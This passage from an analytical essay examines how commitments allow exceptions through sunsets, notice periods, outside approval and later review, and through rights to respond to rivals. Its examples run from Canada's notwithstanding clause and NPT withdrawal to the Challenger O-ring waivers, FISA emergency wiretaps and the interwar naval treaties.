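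Alberta used the clause in 2000 to define marriage as exclusively heterosexual. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that only the federal parliament could decide who may marry, and Alberta let the override expire the next year. It used the clause again in 2025 to end a teachers' strike. The government introduced the bill on October 27 and took it through all three readings effectively in one day (Fluker, 2025, *Back to School Notwithstanding the Charter*). The law imposed a four-year contract on the teachers, but the override lasts five years (ABlawg, 2026), so the legislature may never have to vote on a renewal. Johnson (2025) reported for The Canadian Press that the government invoked the clause four times in that autumn's sitting, including to protect its laws on transgender people.

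Provinces have used the clause about a dozen times since 2018, far more often than in the previous two decades. In *The Notwithstanding Clause in Canada*, Kahana (2023) reviewed its first forty years and judged most uses to be temporary, ameliorative or transitional, but classed three as tyrannical, two of them from the last four years of the period. A renewal vote five years away does not seem to deter governments much. Public anger can lead a government to back down sooner. In 2022 Ontario used the clause to impose a contract on school workers, then repealed the law within two weeks when other unions threatened to join a strike.

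### The Bill 21 ruling

Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. The province attached the override from the start, before any court had considered the law, and renewed it in 2024. Voters had their chance to object in an election before the renewal, and they returned the governing party with more seats.

On November 27, 2026, six of the seven judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) held that Quebec had used the override validly. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner as reasoning that section 33 leaves the merits of an override to legislatures. A legislature need not show a pressing objective, wait for a court to rule against the law first, or give any substantive justification.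 The court unanimously struck down a ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature because it infringed democratic rights that the override does not apply to.

The judges were divided on whether a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights while an override keeps the law in force. CBA National reports a 4–3 majority in favour, as does Macfarlane (2026) in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, is less sure that the court settled the point. Three judges clearly rejected such declarations. Three of the other four would have struck the law down on other grounds, so on Hartery's reading only one judge directly faced the question. A nine-judge panel is due to hear a Saskatchewan case on the question in March 2027.

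If courts can make such declarations, legislators may have to vote on a renewal after a judge has found that the law violates people's rights, much as Quebec's legislators did with the sign law in 1993. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that lawyers expect the ruling to prompt more challenges. But a declaration would not oblige legislators to vote differently, and a government whose voters like the law may lose little by ignoring the declaration.

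### Renewing the USA PATRIOT Act

When the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date reassured members who were uneasy about granting such powers within weeks of the September 11 attacks. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent.

The other two powers let investigators follow a suspect across different phones and obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Congress made them expire at the same time as a third power, which covered suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. It extended all three in 2010 and twice in 2011, the last time until June 2015.

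In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business-records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The powers lapsed for a day in June, and Congress then renewed them until December 2019 in a law that ended bulk collection.

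The expiry date helped those who wanted to change the programme, although it was not what had exposed it. Without a deadline, supporters of bulk collection could have kept it by delaying a vote, but in 2015 they would have lost all three powers if they had delayed.

The powers lapsed in March 2020, after a final short extension. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, and President Trump threatened a veto. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun earlier. Congress had not decided that the powers were unnecessary. When legislators deadlock, a sunset can end a useful measure as easily as a harmful one.

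### When renewal becomes routine

A departure from a commitment can last a long time even if it has a short sunset. If a measure comes up for renewal at the end of each term and each renewal succeeds with probability *p*, the measure will last 1/(1 − *p*) terms on average. With five-year terms, that is 50 years if the chance of renewal is 90 percent and 10 years if it is 50 percent. With one-year terms and a 98 percent chance, it is also 50 years. Shortening the term therefore achieves little if people respond by renewing with less thought, as American presidents do with their yearly emergency notices.

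New evidence seems to lower that chance more than the passage of time does. The people deciding on the phone-records programme in 2015 knew things that those who voted in 2011 mostly did not. Section 33 does not require a Canadian legislature to learn anything before renewing an override. A stricter sunset could require a published report on how the measure had worked, including how often the government had used it and whom it had harmed. Someone other than the measure's main user would have to write the report, because a government that wants to keep a power has little reason to look for evidence against it.

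A different decision-maker can also help, as when Quebec's new government dropped the blanket override. But a change of party is not enough by itself, because whoever holds office tends to find the same powers convenient. Quebec's main parties both renewed the pension overrides, and US presidents of both parties signed extensions of the PATRIOT Act. Ackerman proposed rising vote thresholds for emergencies to give the opposition a say.

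A cap on renewals ends an exception even when no one is willing to refuse another extension. The WTO's Safeguards Agreement allows a government to protect an industry for up to four years and then extend the protection, but normally for no more than eight years in total. To extend it, the government must find that the industry still needs protection and have evidence that the industry is adjusting to competition. If a measure lasts more than a year, the government must also loosen it at regular intervals. These rules make it hard to turn a temporary measure into a permanent one, and the waiting period before reuse stops a government from simply starting again.

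A time limit, like a bar on reuse, fails when the emergency outlasts it. It therefore suits problems that the party can solve in the time allowed. A protected industry can modernise in eight years, or at least find out that it will not survive, but a government cannot promise to end a war by a set date.

### Treaties with an end date

A sunset can also apply to a whole commitment, such as a treaty. If nobody renews the treaty, the parties are no longer bound by it, whereas the expiry of an exception brings back the ordinary rule.

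Koremenos has studied both kinds of flexibility in a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and finds that limited duration is common. She argues that this is mainly because governments often cannot tell in advance how an agreement's benefits will be shared. A fixed term limits how long a country can be stuck with a bad bargain and gives the parties time to learn how the agreement works. The best term depends on how quickly they can learn this and how hard it is to renegotiate. If results vary a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to the agreement, a short term would end before anyone could draw conclusions.

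The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, is one of her main examples. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. Countries that would be giving up the option of nuclear weapons, such as Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to do so forever without knowing how the treaty would affect their security and nuclear industries. The two sides compromised on a 25-year term, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995, after 25 years of experience with the treaty, the parties extended it indefinitely.

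### North Korea's notice

Under Article X, a country can also leave the NPT at any time if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. Because the country largely judges for itself whether the condition is met, the main constraints are the delay and the duty to give reasons in public.

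North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993. International inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and demanded access to two sites that North Korea called military. It complained that the inspectors were biased and that the United States and South Korea were holding threatening military exercises.

The three months gave others time to respond. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, and in June American and North Korean diplomats met in New York. On June 11, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea announced that it had "suspended" it. Further talks led to a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. This outcome can't be credited to the notice period alone, since North Korea may have wanted a bargain from the beginning. But the deadline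 gave both sides a reason to negotiate quickly, and North Korea was still bound by the treaty while they did.

The 1994 agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On January 10, 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

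North Korea's argument depends on whether a country can suspend its notice of withdrawal and resume the notice period ten years later. Article X of the NPT does not mention suspending a notice. Under the general law of treaties, a country may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it would then have to give a new one. The purpose of the notice period also counts against North Korea, because other countries could hardly have used days in 1993 to respond to the crisis of 2003. The NPT's members have never formally settled whether or when North Korea left. Drafters could prevent this dispute with one sentence saying that a party that revokes or suspends its notice must start the notice period again from the beginning.

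Insisting on the full three months' notice would probably have changed little. By the end of that period, North Korea had restarted its reactor, and the Security Council had expressed concern but taken no action. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Notice had been useful in 1993 because other governments were willing to bargain during it, but in 2003 they could not agree on a response.

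Three months is also short compared with the time it takes to build a weapons programme. A country can acquire reactors and expertise while it belongs to the NPT, then leave when it is nearly ready. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and Russia had a notice period of six months, but it still ended in 2019 when that period expired.

### Leaving the landmine ban during a war

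The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Article 20 lets a country withdraw if it gives six months' notice and fully explains its reasons. If the country is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Without this rule, a country that was attacked could drop the ban during the war, when armies are most likely to want landmines. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners and the wounded have a similar rule.

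In 2025 five European countries used Article 20 to withdraw in peacetime. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. All of them border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used landmines extensively in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they needed every available means to deter an invasion. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

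The wartime rule gives a threatened country a reason to leave early. A government that could withdraw on the day of an invasion might stay in the convention and hope never to need mines. Under Article 20, it has to give notice at least six months before a war that may never happen. The five countries might have left anyway, since they wanted to prepare defences in advance. But if a country worries mainly about being trapped, the rule that strengthens the ban in wartime also makes that country more likely to leave during a tense peace.

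Ukraine was already at war when President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, so under Article 20 the withdrawal could not have taken effect while the fighting continued. In July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. The general law of treaties allows suspension in some situations, such as after a fundamental change of circumstances, but other members objected that the convention contains no right to suspend it. Their case seems strong, because the members promised "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and a country that could suspend this promise during a war would not need to wait for the war to end before withdrawing.

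Ukraine's position is also easy to understand. It was fighting for survival against an enemy that was not bound by the ban. It could not lawfully have left until the emergency had passed, so for its purposes the convention had no exception. The drafters intended this, but they could not make a country in that position accept it. Ukraine instead improvised the kind of departure that escape clauses are supposed to prevent.

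### How long the delay should be

A waiting period must be short enough for the exception to help in the emergency, but long enough for others to respond. North Korea's one day of notice in 2003, when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is an especially clear example of a period too short to restrain anyone. The right length is less obvious for most commitments, because emergencies and responses both vary in length.

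Suppose emergencies end at random, after six months on average, and other parties need three months on average to investigate, negotiate or prepare. With a notice period of *n* months, the share of emergencies that outlast it is *e*^(−*n*/6), and the chance that others have responded in time is 1 − *e*^(−*n*/3).

| Notice period | Emergencies still going when it ends | Chance that others have responded |
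|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 28% |
| 3 months | 61% | 63% |
| 6 months | 37% | 86% |
| 12 months | 14% | 98% |

Lengthening the notice period from one month to three more than doubles the chance of a response, but about a quarter more of the emergencies end before the exception becomes available. Lengthening it from six months to twelve adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of a response, and most of the emergencies that outlast six months end before the twelve are up. In some of the emergencies that end during the notice period, the delay has worked, because the party finds that it did not need to depart from the commitment. Others end because the harm has already happened. The right length depends on whether waiting does irreversible damage or is merely uncomfortable, and on whether the departure can be undone.

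A single waiting period also has to cover both brief departures and lasting ones, such as a country's exit from the NPT. A commitment can instead allow a brief departure immediately and require notice for a longer one. The party could then respond to a sudden danger while others examined its case for continuing the departure. The immediate departure would need a fixed expiry date and a limit on repetition, or the party could string short departures together and never give notice.

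## Outside approval and later review

During a waiting period, other parties can object to a departure, but they usually have no power to stop it. Outside approval gives that power to a body that does not answer to the party seeking the exception. A commitment can require this approval before the departure, or let the party act first and answer for it in a later review. In 1985, NASA in practice had neither check on a series of waivers for the space shuttle's boosters.

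### The Challenger waivers

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Each was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the hot gas inside. In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster that had flown in April and found that the first ring in the joint near the nozzle had never sealed. Gas had eroded that ring by 0.171 inches and had begun to erode the second. The latest predicted maximum was 0.070 inches.

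Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, he responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

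Mulloy told the commission that he could waive the constraint because he had "ultimate responsibility" for the launch readiness of the boosters. He therefore decided whether the problem should stop a launch while also being responsible for having the boosters ready for it. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that this target put pressure on the whole agency. If Mulloy had refused a waiver, his own project would have delayed the launch.

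The project justified flying by arguing that the damage fell within past experience, but each flight that returned safely with damaged rings widened that experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The project also relied on a stronger leak test to prove that the first ring would seal. That test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which gave the hot gas a path to them. The nozzle joint was damaged on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200.

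NASA's rules required the project to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but it did not. The Rogers Commission found that the programme manager, the head of space flight at headquarters and the launch director did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Staff then marked the problem as closed by mistake, so the records for Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, listed neither a constraint nor a waiver. A booster joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

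The joint that failed was a field joint, which connected two segments of the booster. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, so the waivers did not directly permit the fatal flaw. But the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the commission, pointed out that if the erosion analysis was wrong for one joint, engineers should have distrusted it for the other. A serious review of the constraint might well have led them to examine the field joint, whose second ring was a less reliable backup than the nozzle joint's.

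The two inquiries disagreed about how much a more senior reviewer would have helped. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, including the objections the contractor's engineers raised the night before. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that hearing those objections would have changed the outcome. Headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985 and let the flights continue. The programme manager also relied on Marshall for advice about the boosters, so he would probably have asked the same people who had already decided to fly.

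An earlier waiver supports the committee's doubts. A second signature adds little if the signer depends on the first person's account. NASA required critical parts to have a backup, and by 1983 the field joint no longer met that standard. The Rogers Commission reports that the programme manager approved the joint's new classification and the waiver request after a telephone call with Mulloy. The manager got written agreement from some colleagues in Houston but never convened the board that was supposed to consider such changes.

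### Asking first or answering afterwards

Later review could not have undone the Challenger launch, whereas a delay would have meant only lost time and extra expense for NASA. In other emergencies, waiting causes the damage. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer takes seven days and never makes a mistake, and that a fifth of requests are unjustified. Each day that a justified departure from the commitment has to wait does 10 units of harm, as does each day of an unjustified departure. Irreversible harm, where it occurs, adds 500 units.

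| What does irreversible harm | Average cost of asking first | Average cost of acting first | Share of unjustified requests above which asking first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 14 | 50% |
| An unjustified departure | 56 | 114 | 11% |
| Waiting when the departure is justified | 456 | 14 | 89% |
| Both | 456 | 114 | 50% |

Asking first is clearly better in the second row, which resembles a shuttle launch. Acting first is better in the third, which resembles an in-flight emergency, where a pilot may break a rule at once and explain later. If both mistakes are irreversible, the better choice depends on how often people would misuse the exception.

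The example probably makes later review look better than it is. Parties are likely to make more unjustified departures without prior screening, and a reviewer may find it harder to stop one that has already begun. Many systems that let a party act first therefore also narrow the trigger, set a short deadline for review, or take away some of the benefit if the reviewer disapproves.

### The nuclear emergency rule

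American nuclear plants operate under licence conditions and technical specifications that specify, for example, which safety systems must be working. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from these in an emergency only when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent.

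Section 50.54(y) adds that a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens. The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person with this authority, according to *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants. The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour.

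Like Mulloy, the senior operator works for the organisation that wants the departure, so their approval is not outside approval. But the trigger excludes commercial reasons, and the NRC learns about the departure almost immediately. The NRC also licenses senior operators individually, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

Sometimes a plant unexpectedly falls out of compliance with a requirement that would force it to shut down without making anyone safer. The emergency rule does not cover this, but the company can ask the regulator not to enforce the requirement for a time, under a procedure described in the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. The regulator decides, and the company has a strong financial interest in the decision.

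A separate provision allows departures in a national security emergency, which only Congress or the president can establish. The NRC must convey the military objectives to the plant. Reactor staff can recognise an immediate danger to the public, but they have no special knowledge of what national defence requires. The eCFR's newer rules for advanced reactors include the same public-safety exception, which also requires a licensed operator's approval.

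### Emergency surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Investigators normally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before they start. If an emergency leaves no time to obtain an order and the facts would justify one, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap immediately. The government must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. Congress extended this limit from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001, and to seven days in 2008.

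The surveillance must stop if the court refuses an order, or after seven days if the court has not issued one. In either case, the government cannot use what it gathered as evidence in any court or official proceeding. It also cannot use or disclose information about Americans in other ways without their consent, unless the attorney general finds that the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

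This sanction is stronger than a report after the event, because the government loses much of what it gained by acting early. It is strongest when investigators want to prosecute somebody. It is weaker in intelligence work, because an officer who has listened to a call cannot forget it, and the broader ban on use protects Americans and permanent residents but not foreigners.

The court is less of a rubber stamp than its refusal rate suggests, because that rate omits changes that the court demanded before approving an order. From 1979 to 2012 it refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, or roughly 0.04 percent. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24 percent of applications over three months. The federal courts now publish fuller statistics, which include some applications that the government withdrew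 after learning that the court would not grant them. In 2017 the court considered 1,614 applications, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 completely.

Even the fuller figures are weak evidence of how strict the court is. Government lawyers learn what its judges will accept and drop weak applications before submitting them. If they submitted only applications with at least a 99 percent chance of success, the court would refuse no more than about 1 percent, whether its standard was strict or lax. The published totals also do not separate emergency applications from ordinary ones, so they cannot show how often the attorney general wrongly declares an emergency.

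Checking the applications themselves is more informative. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined four approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors and omissions. He then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and he found apparent errors in all of the remaining 25. The department later judged nearly all of those errors minor. Still, the judges had approved the Page applications without knowing facts that weakened the government's case. Judges usually hear only from the government in these cases, so an omission can mislead even a careful one.

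### Human rights derogations

A government that derogates from a human rights treaty also acts before its decision is reviewed, and the review may take years. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) lets a government suspend some rights in an officially proclaimed public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and without discriminating solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must immediately tell the treaty's other members, through the UN secretary-general, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends.

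Some rights have no emergency exception. Under the ICCPR, a government can never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought and religion, among others. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar but shorter list, which also includes the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective criminal punishment. Because of these limits, a reviewer has to establish only whether torture took place, not whether the emergency was bad enough to justify it.

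Review under the ICCPR is fairly weak, because the UN Human Rights Committee can criticise a derogation but cannot enforce its conclusions. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, but it tends to defer to governments on whether an emergency exists and to examine their response more closely. In an unusual decision in 1969, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, rejected the emergency claimed by the Greek colonels who had seized power in 1967, finding that there had been no threat to the life of the nation.

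Britain derogated after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. In December 2004 its highest court, then part of the House of Lords, ruled against the policy by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they could not see why it required detaining foreigners when British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. The court could not order the detainees' release, and some had been held for more than three years by the time Parliament replaced the policy in March 2005. The European court reached much the same conclusion in 2009 and awarded the successful applicants less than €4,000 each.

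Later review changed British policy and probably made later governments more careful, but it did little for the people who had already spent years in detention. Detention does irreversible harm from the first day, so there is a strong case for having a judge approve it early. A government can detain a suspect for a few days while it prepares its evidence, much as it can begin a wiretap before applying to the surveillance court.

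In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) used global data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007, and found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to file derogations. They argue that this is because leaders in these countries have to answer to voters and judges at home. Filing a derogation gives them time to deal with the crisis and lets them assure voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary.

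A government with weak courts and no serious elections has less reason to file a notice of derogation, because it can violate rights without one. The number of derogations is so poor a measure of how badly governments behave in emergencies that a country that files none may be behaving worst. The study also suggests that the duty to notify works mainly where people in the country can use the notice against the government. The study cannot show how much the duty itself improves conduct, since countries with strong courts would probably treat people better anyway.

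### The EU's exception for defence spending

Under the European Union's fiscal rules, each member government agrees to limit the growth of its spending for several years and needs prior approval to depart from that commitment. A 2024 reform added a national escape clause for exceptional circumstances that are outside a country's control and have a major impact on its public finances. The government must apply to use the clause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses the request, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides. The departure must have an end date and must not endanger the country's finances in the medium term.

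In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to use the clause to rearm in response to Russia's war against Ukraine. It capped the extra spending at 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028 and restricted it to increases in defence spending. A country with a GDP of €400 billion could exceed its limit by up to €6 billion a year, or €24 billion over the four years. The Council approved requests from 15 countries in July and from Germany in October.

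In March 2020 the EU activated a different, less precise clause, which relaxed the rules for every member because of the pandemic. It had no numerical cap and no end date at the start, and it stayed in force until the end of 2023.

The approval process in 2025 probably did little to screen requests. The Commission had suggested the departures that it then assessed, and many of the ministers who voted on other countries' requests had made requests of their own. Whether the trigger was met is also debatable, because Russia's war was outside these governments' control but how much to spend on defence was partly their choice. The cap and the end date are more reliable limits because they do not depend on anyone refusing a request. They could still fail in 2028 if most members want an extension, since the same governments would decide.

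### What makes a reviewer independent

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003. It had promised a stronger safety organisation after losing Challenger, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find one. Instead, the Board found a declining safety culture and overconfident managers. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

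Whoever appoints reviewers and can promote or dismiss them can influence their decisions. Before the Challenger accident, the head of reliability and quality at Marshall reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. The judges of the surveillance court are much better protected. The chief justice chooses them from sitting federal judges, who have life tenure, for a single term of up to seven years. The government, which appears before them, cannot remove or reappoint them. Choosing reviewers from the party's peers, as the EU does, is riskier because they may approve a request in the hope of similar treatment.

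Underfunding can weaken a reviewer even when no one interferes in its decisions. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety and reliability and another spent a tenth. The safety staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center shrank as the number of flights rose. A reviewer's budget should therefore come from outside the project and grow with the number of requests it reviews.

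Access to information is harder to guarantee, because the party seeking the exception usually knows most about it. The shuttle's senior managers had the authority to stop a launch but did not know about the constraint. The surveillance court's judges were highly capable but saw incomplete files. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside experts to argue against the government in important cases, and audits like the inspector general's can check whether the files were accurate. Reviewers also need the technical knowledge to question what they receive, and the people who have it often work for the party seeking the exception or its contractors. The trust and external reviewers with a role in Anthropic's safety policy face the same difficulty.

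A reviewer who can only advise may have little effect. Congress created a safety panel for NASA in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. The panel could review plans NASA referred to it and give advice, but up to four of its nine members could come from NASA, and its staff were NASA employees. There is no sign that it examined the details of the booster joint. The House Committee on Science and Technology noticed a related problem with contractors, who could express concern on the day of a launch without telling NASA to stop. They would then not have delayed a successful flight, but could point to their warning if it failed. The committee recommended that contractors give a clear answer just before each launch.

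The power to refuse can also make a reviewer too cautious. A reviewer who is blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to reject almost everything, and the party may then work around the reviewer. One remedy is to make the reviewer publish reasons for refusals as well as approvals. Another is to let the party act for a few days while it waits for an answer, if the action is reversible.

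The reviewer also needs control over when a problem counts as solved. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the contractor's proposal to close the O-ring problem, but a database entry closed it anyway, and nobody raised the constraint again before Challenger flew. The Columbia board wanted its proposed authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, so that a project could not avoid asking for a waiver by declaring it no longer needed one.

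## Exceptions for rivals' actions in arms treaties

Governments that sign arms treaties make their own restraint depend on what their rivals do, and rarely give an outside body the power to approve or refuse a departure. A country that limits its weapons while a rival builds more may lose a war, and nobody could compensate it afterwards. If both build more, each spends a great deal and neither is safer. Each will therefore accept a limit only if the other does. Some AI companies now give a similar reason for exceptions in their safety policies.

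Arms treaties let countries respond to a rival's actions in two ways. A right to match lets a country exceed a limit because a rival has done so, while the rest of the agreement stays in force. A right to leave lets the country end all of its obligations, including any that the rival still respects. According to Helfer, the departing country generally judges its own reasons for leaving, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

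### The naval escalator clauses

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Two more naval treaties followed in London, in 1930 and 1936. France and Italy declined the first treaty's limits on smaller warships, and Japan and Italy did not sign the second. *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938), an editorial in the New Zealand Herald, explains that both treaties had "escalator clauses" because the countries that accepted the limits wanted to be free to respond if an outsider built more. The National Library of New Zealand has the 1930 text, and NavWeaps has the 1936 text under the title *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

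| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | Notice | How far limits can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New warships built by a country outside the limits | The government that feels threatened | Notification with reasons, but no waiting period | No cap, and the other parties may increase in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4 | A party to the 1922 treaty fails to accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns by April 1, 1937 | Nobody needs to, because the change is automatic | None | To 16 inches |
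| 1936, Article 25 | An outside country authorises, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits | Each government, with no stated standard of proof | Three months, with reasons and consultation | As far as each government considers necessary |

Article 21 left almost everything to the government using it. In May 1936 Winston Churchill, then out of office, asked in Parliament which tribunal would settle what the treaty required. The minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, answered that there was none and that governments had to rely on their own "judgment and good faith", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 May 1936 vol 312 cc378-9* (1936).

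Two months later Britain invoked the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report from that September, describes the replies. The United States "very reluctantly" kept the same amount. Japan was entitled to about 28,000 tons more but did not have enough old destroyers. It proposed to make up much of the shortfall with submarines, although Article 21 allowed a matching increase only in the type of ship the first country had named.

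The United States solved this by asking Japan to invoke the clause for itself. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American position that Japan would then be the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. Japan cited the needs of national defence in the current international situation. Britain gave much the same reason that month when it considered keeping five old cruisers, as Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4* (1936) shows. Article 21 was more specific and required new construction by an outside country. The ships were old and the treaty expired at the end of the year, so little was at stake, but within six years the parties had largely stopped applying that requirement.

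### Bigger guns and bigger ships

The 1936 treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and, provisionally, to 14-inch guns. Britain urged Japan to accept the gun limit, but Japan replied that it would not accept limits on the size of ships and guns without limits on their number (Hull, 1937, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*). Japan formally refused in March 1937, and the gun limit rose to 16 inches.

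Britain gained little from the higher limit at first. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the Navy General Board, explains that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, months before the deadline. It therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, while the United States, on a slightly later schedule, could switch to 16-inch guns. A right to match a rival is less useful to a country that has to commit before it knows what the rival will do.

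Raising the tonnage limit was harder, because Article 25 allowed it only if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons, according to NavWeaps' history of the intelligence. On February 5, Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it explicitly assured them that such reports were unfounded (British account in Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8*, 1938).

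Japan refused a week later, arguing in the reply quoted by ibiblio that sharing information alone would not bring about fair disarmament without limits on numbers. Japanese naval circles also held that a weaker navy needed secrecy. Japan had signed no treaty obliging it to answer, and a navy with nothing to hide might have refused for the same reasons.

American officials knew that their evidence was incomplete. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* reports that the navy wanted to use Article 25, but that Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, thought the government could not certify that Japan had built or authorised such ships. Davis preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances. It would have let the United States change its building programme for that year, but not exceed the size limits.

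In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, dated March 8, Secretary of State Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He argued that Japan's refusal to provide information itself affected American security, but such a refusal was not the trigger in Article 25. He also wanted no upper limit on the size of American battleships or their guns.

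France could not confirm the reports either, and would not invoke the clause unless another European country exceeded 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States did invoke it. According to *Navy Strength*, an early April press report on Papers Past, Britain reasoned that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them.

The three months of consultation did restrain the response. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because its dockyards could not take much wider ships. On June 30 the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons. The British navy minister called this the lowest figure they could all accept and said Britain would stay at 40,000 for the time being (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2*, 1938). The United States used the new limit for its fast Iowa-class battleships.

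The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun building the Yamato in November 1937. The finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. As late as October 1942, the American naval intelligence office estimated that the new ships displaced 35,000 tons and carried 16-inch guns.

### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production. Many governments joined on condition that they could respond to a breach. According to NTI, France's 1926 reservation bound it only towards other parties, and freed it from the ban against any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. The Soviet Union and Britain made similar reservations. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use the weapons first.

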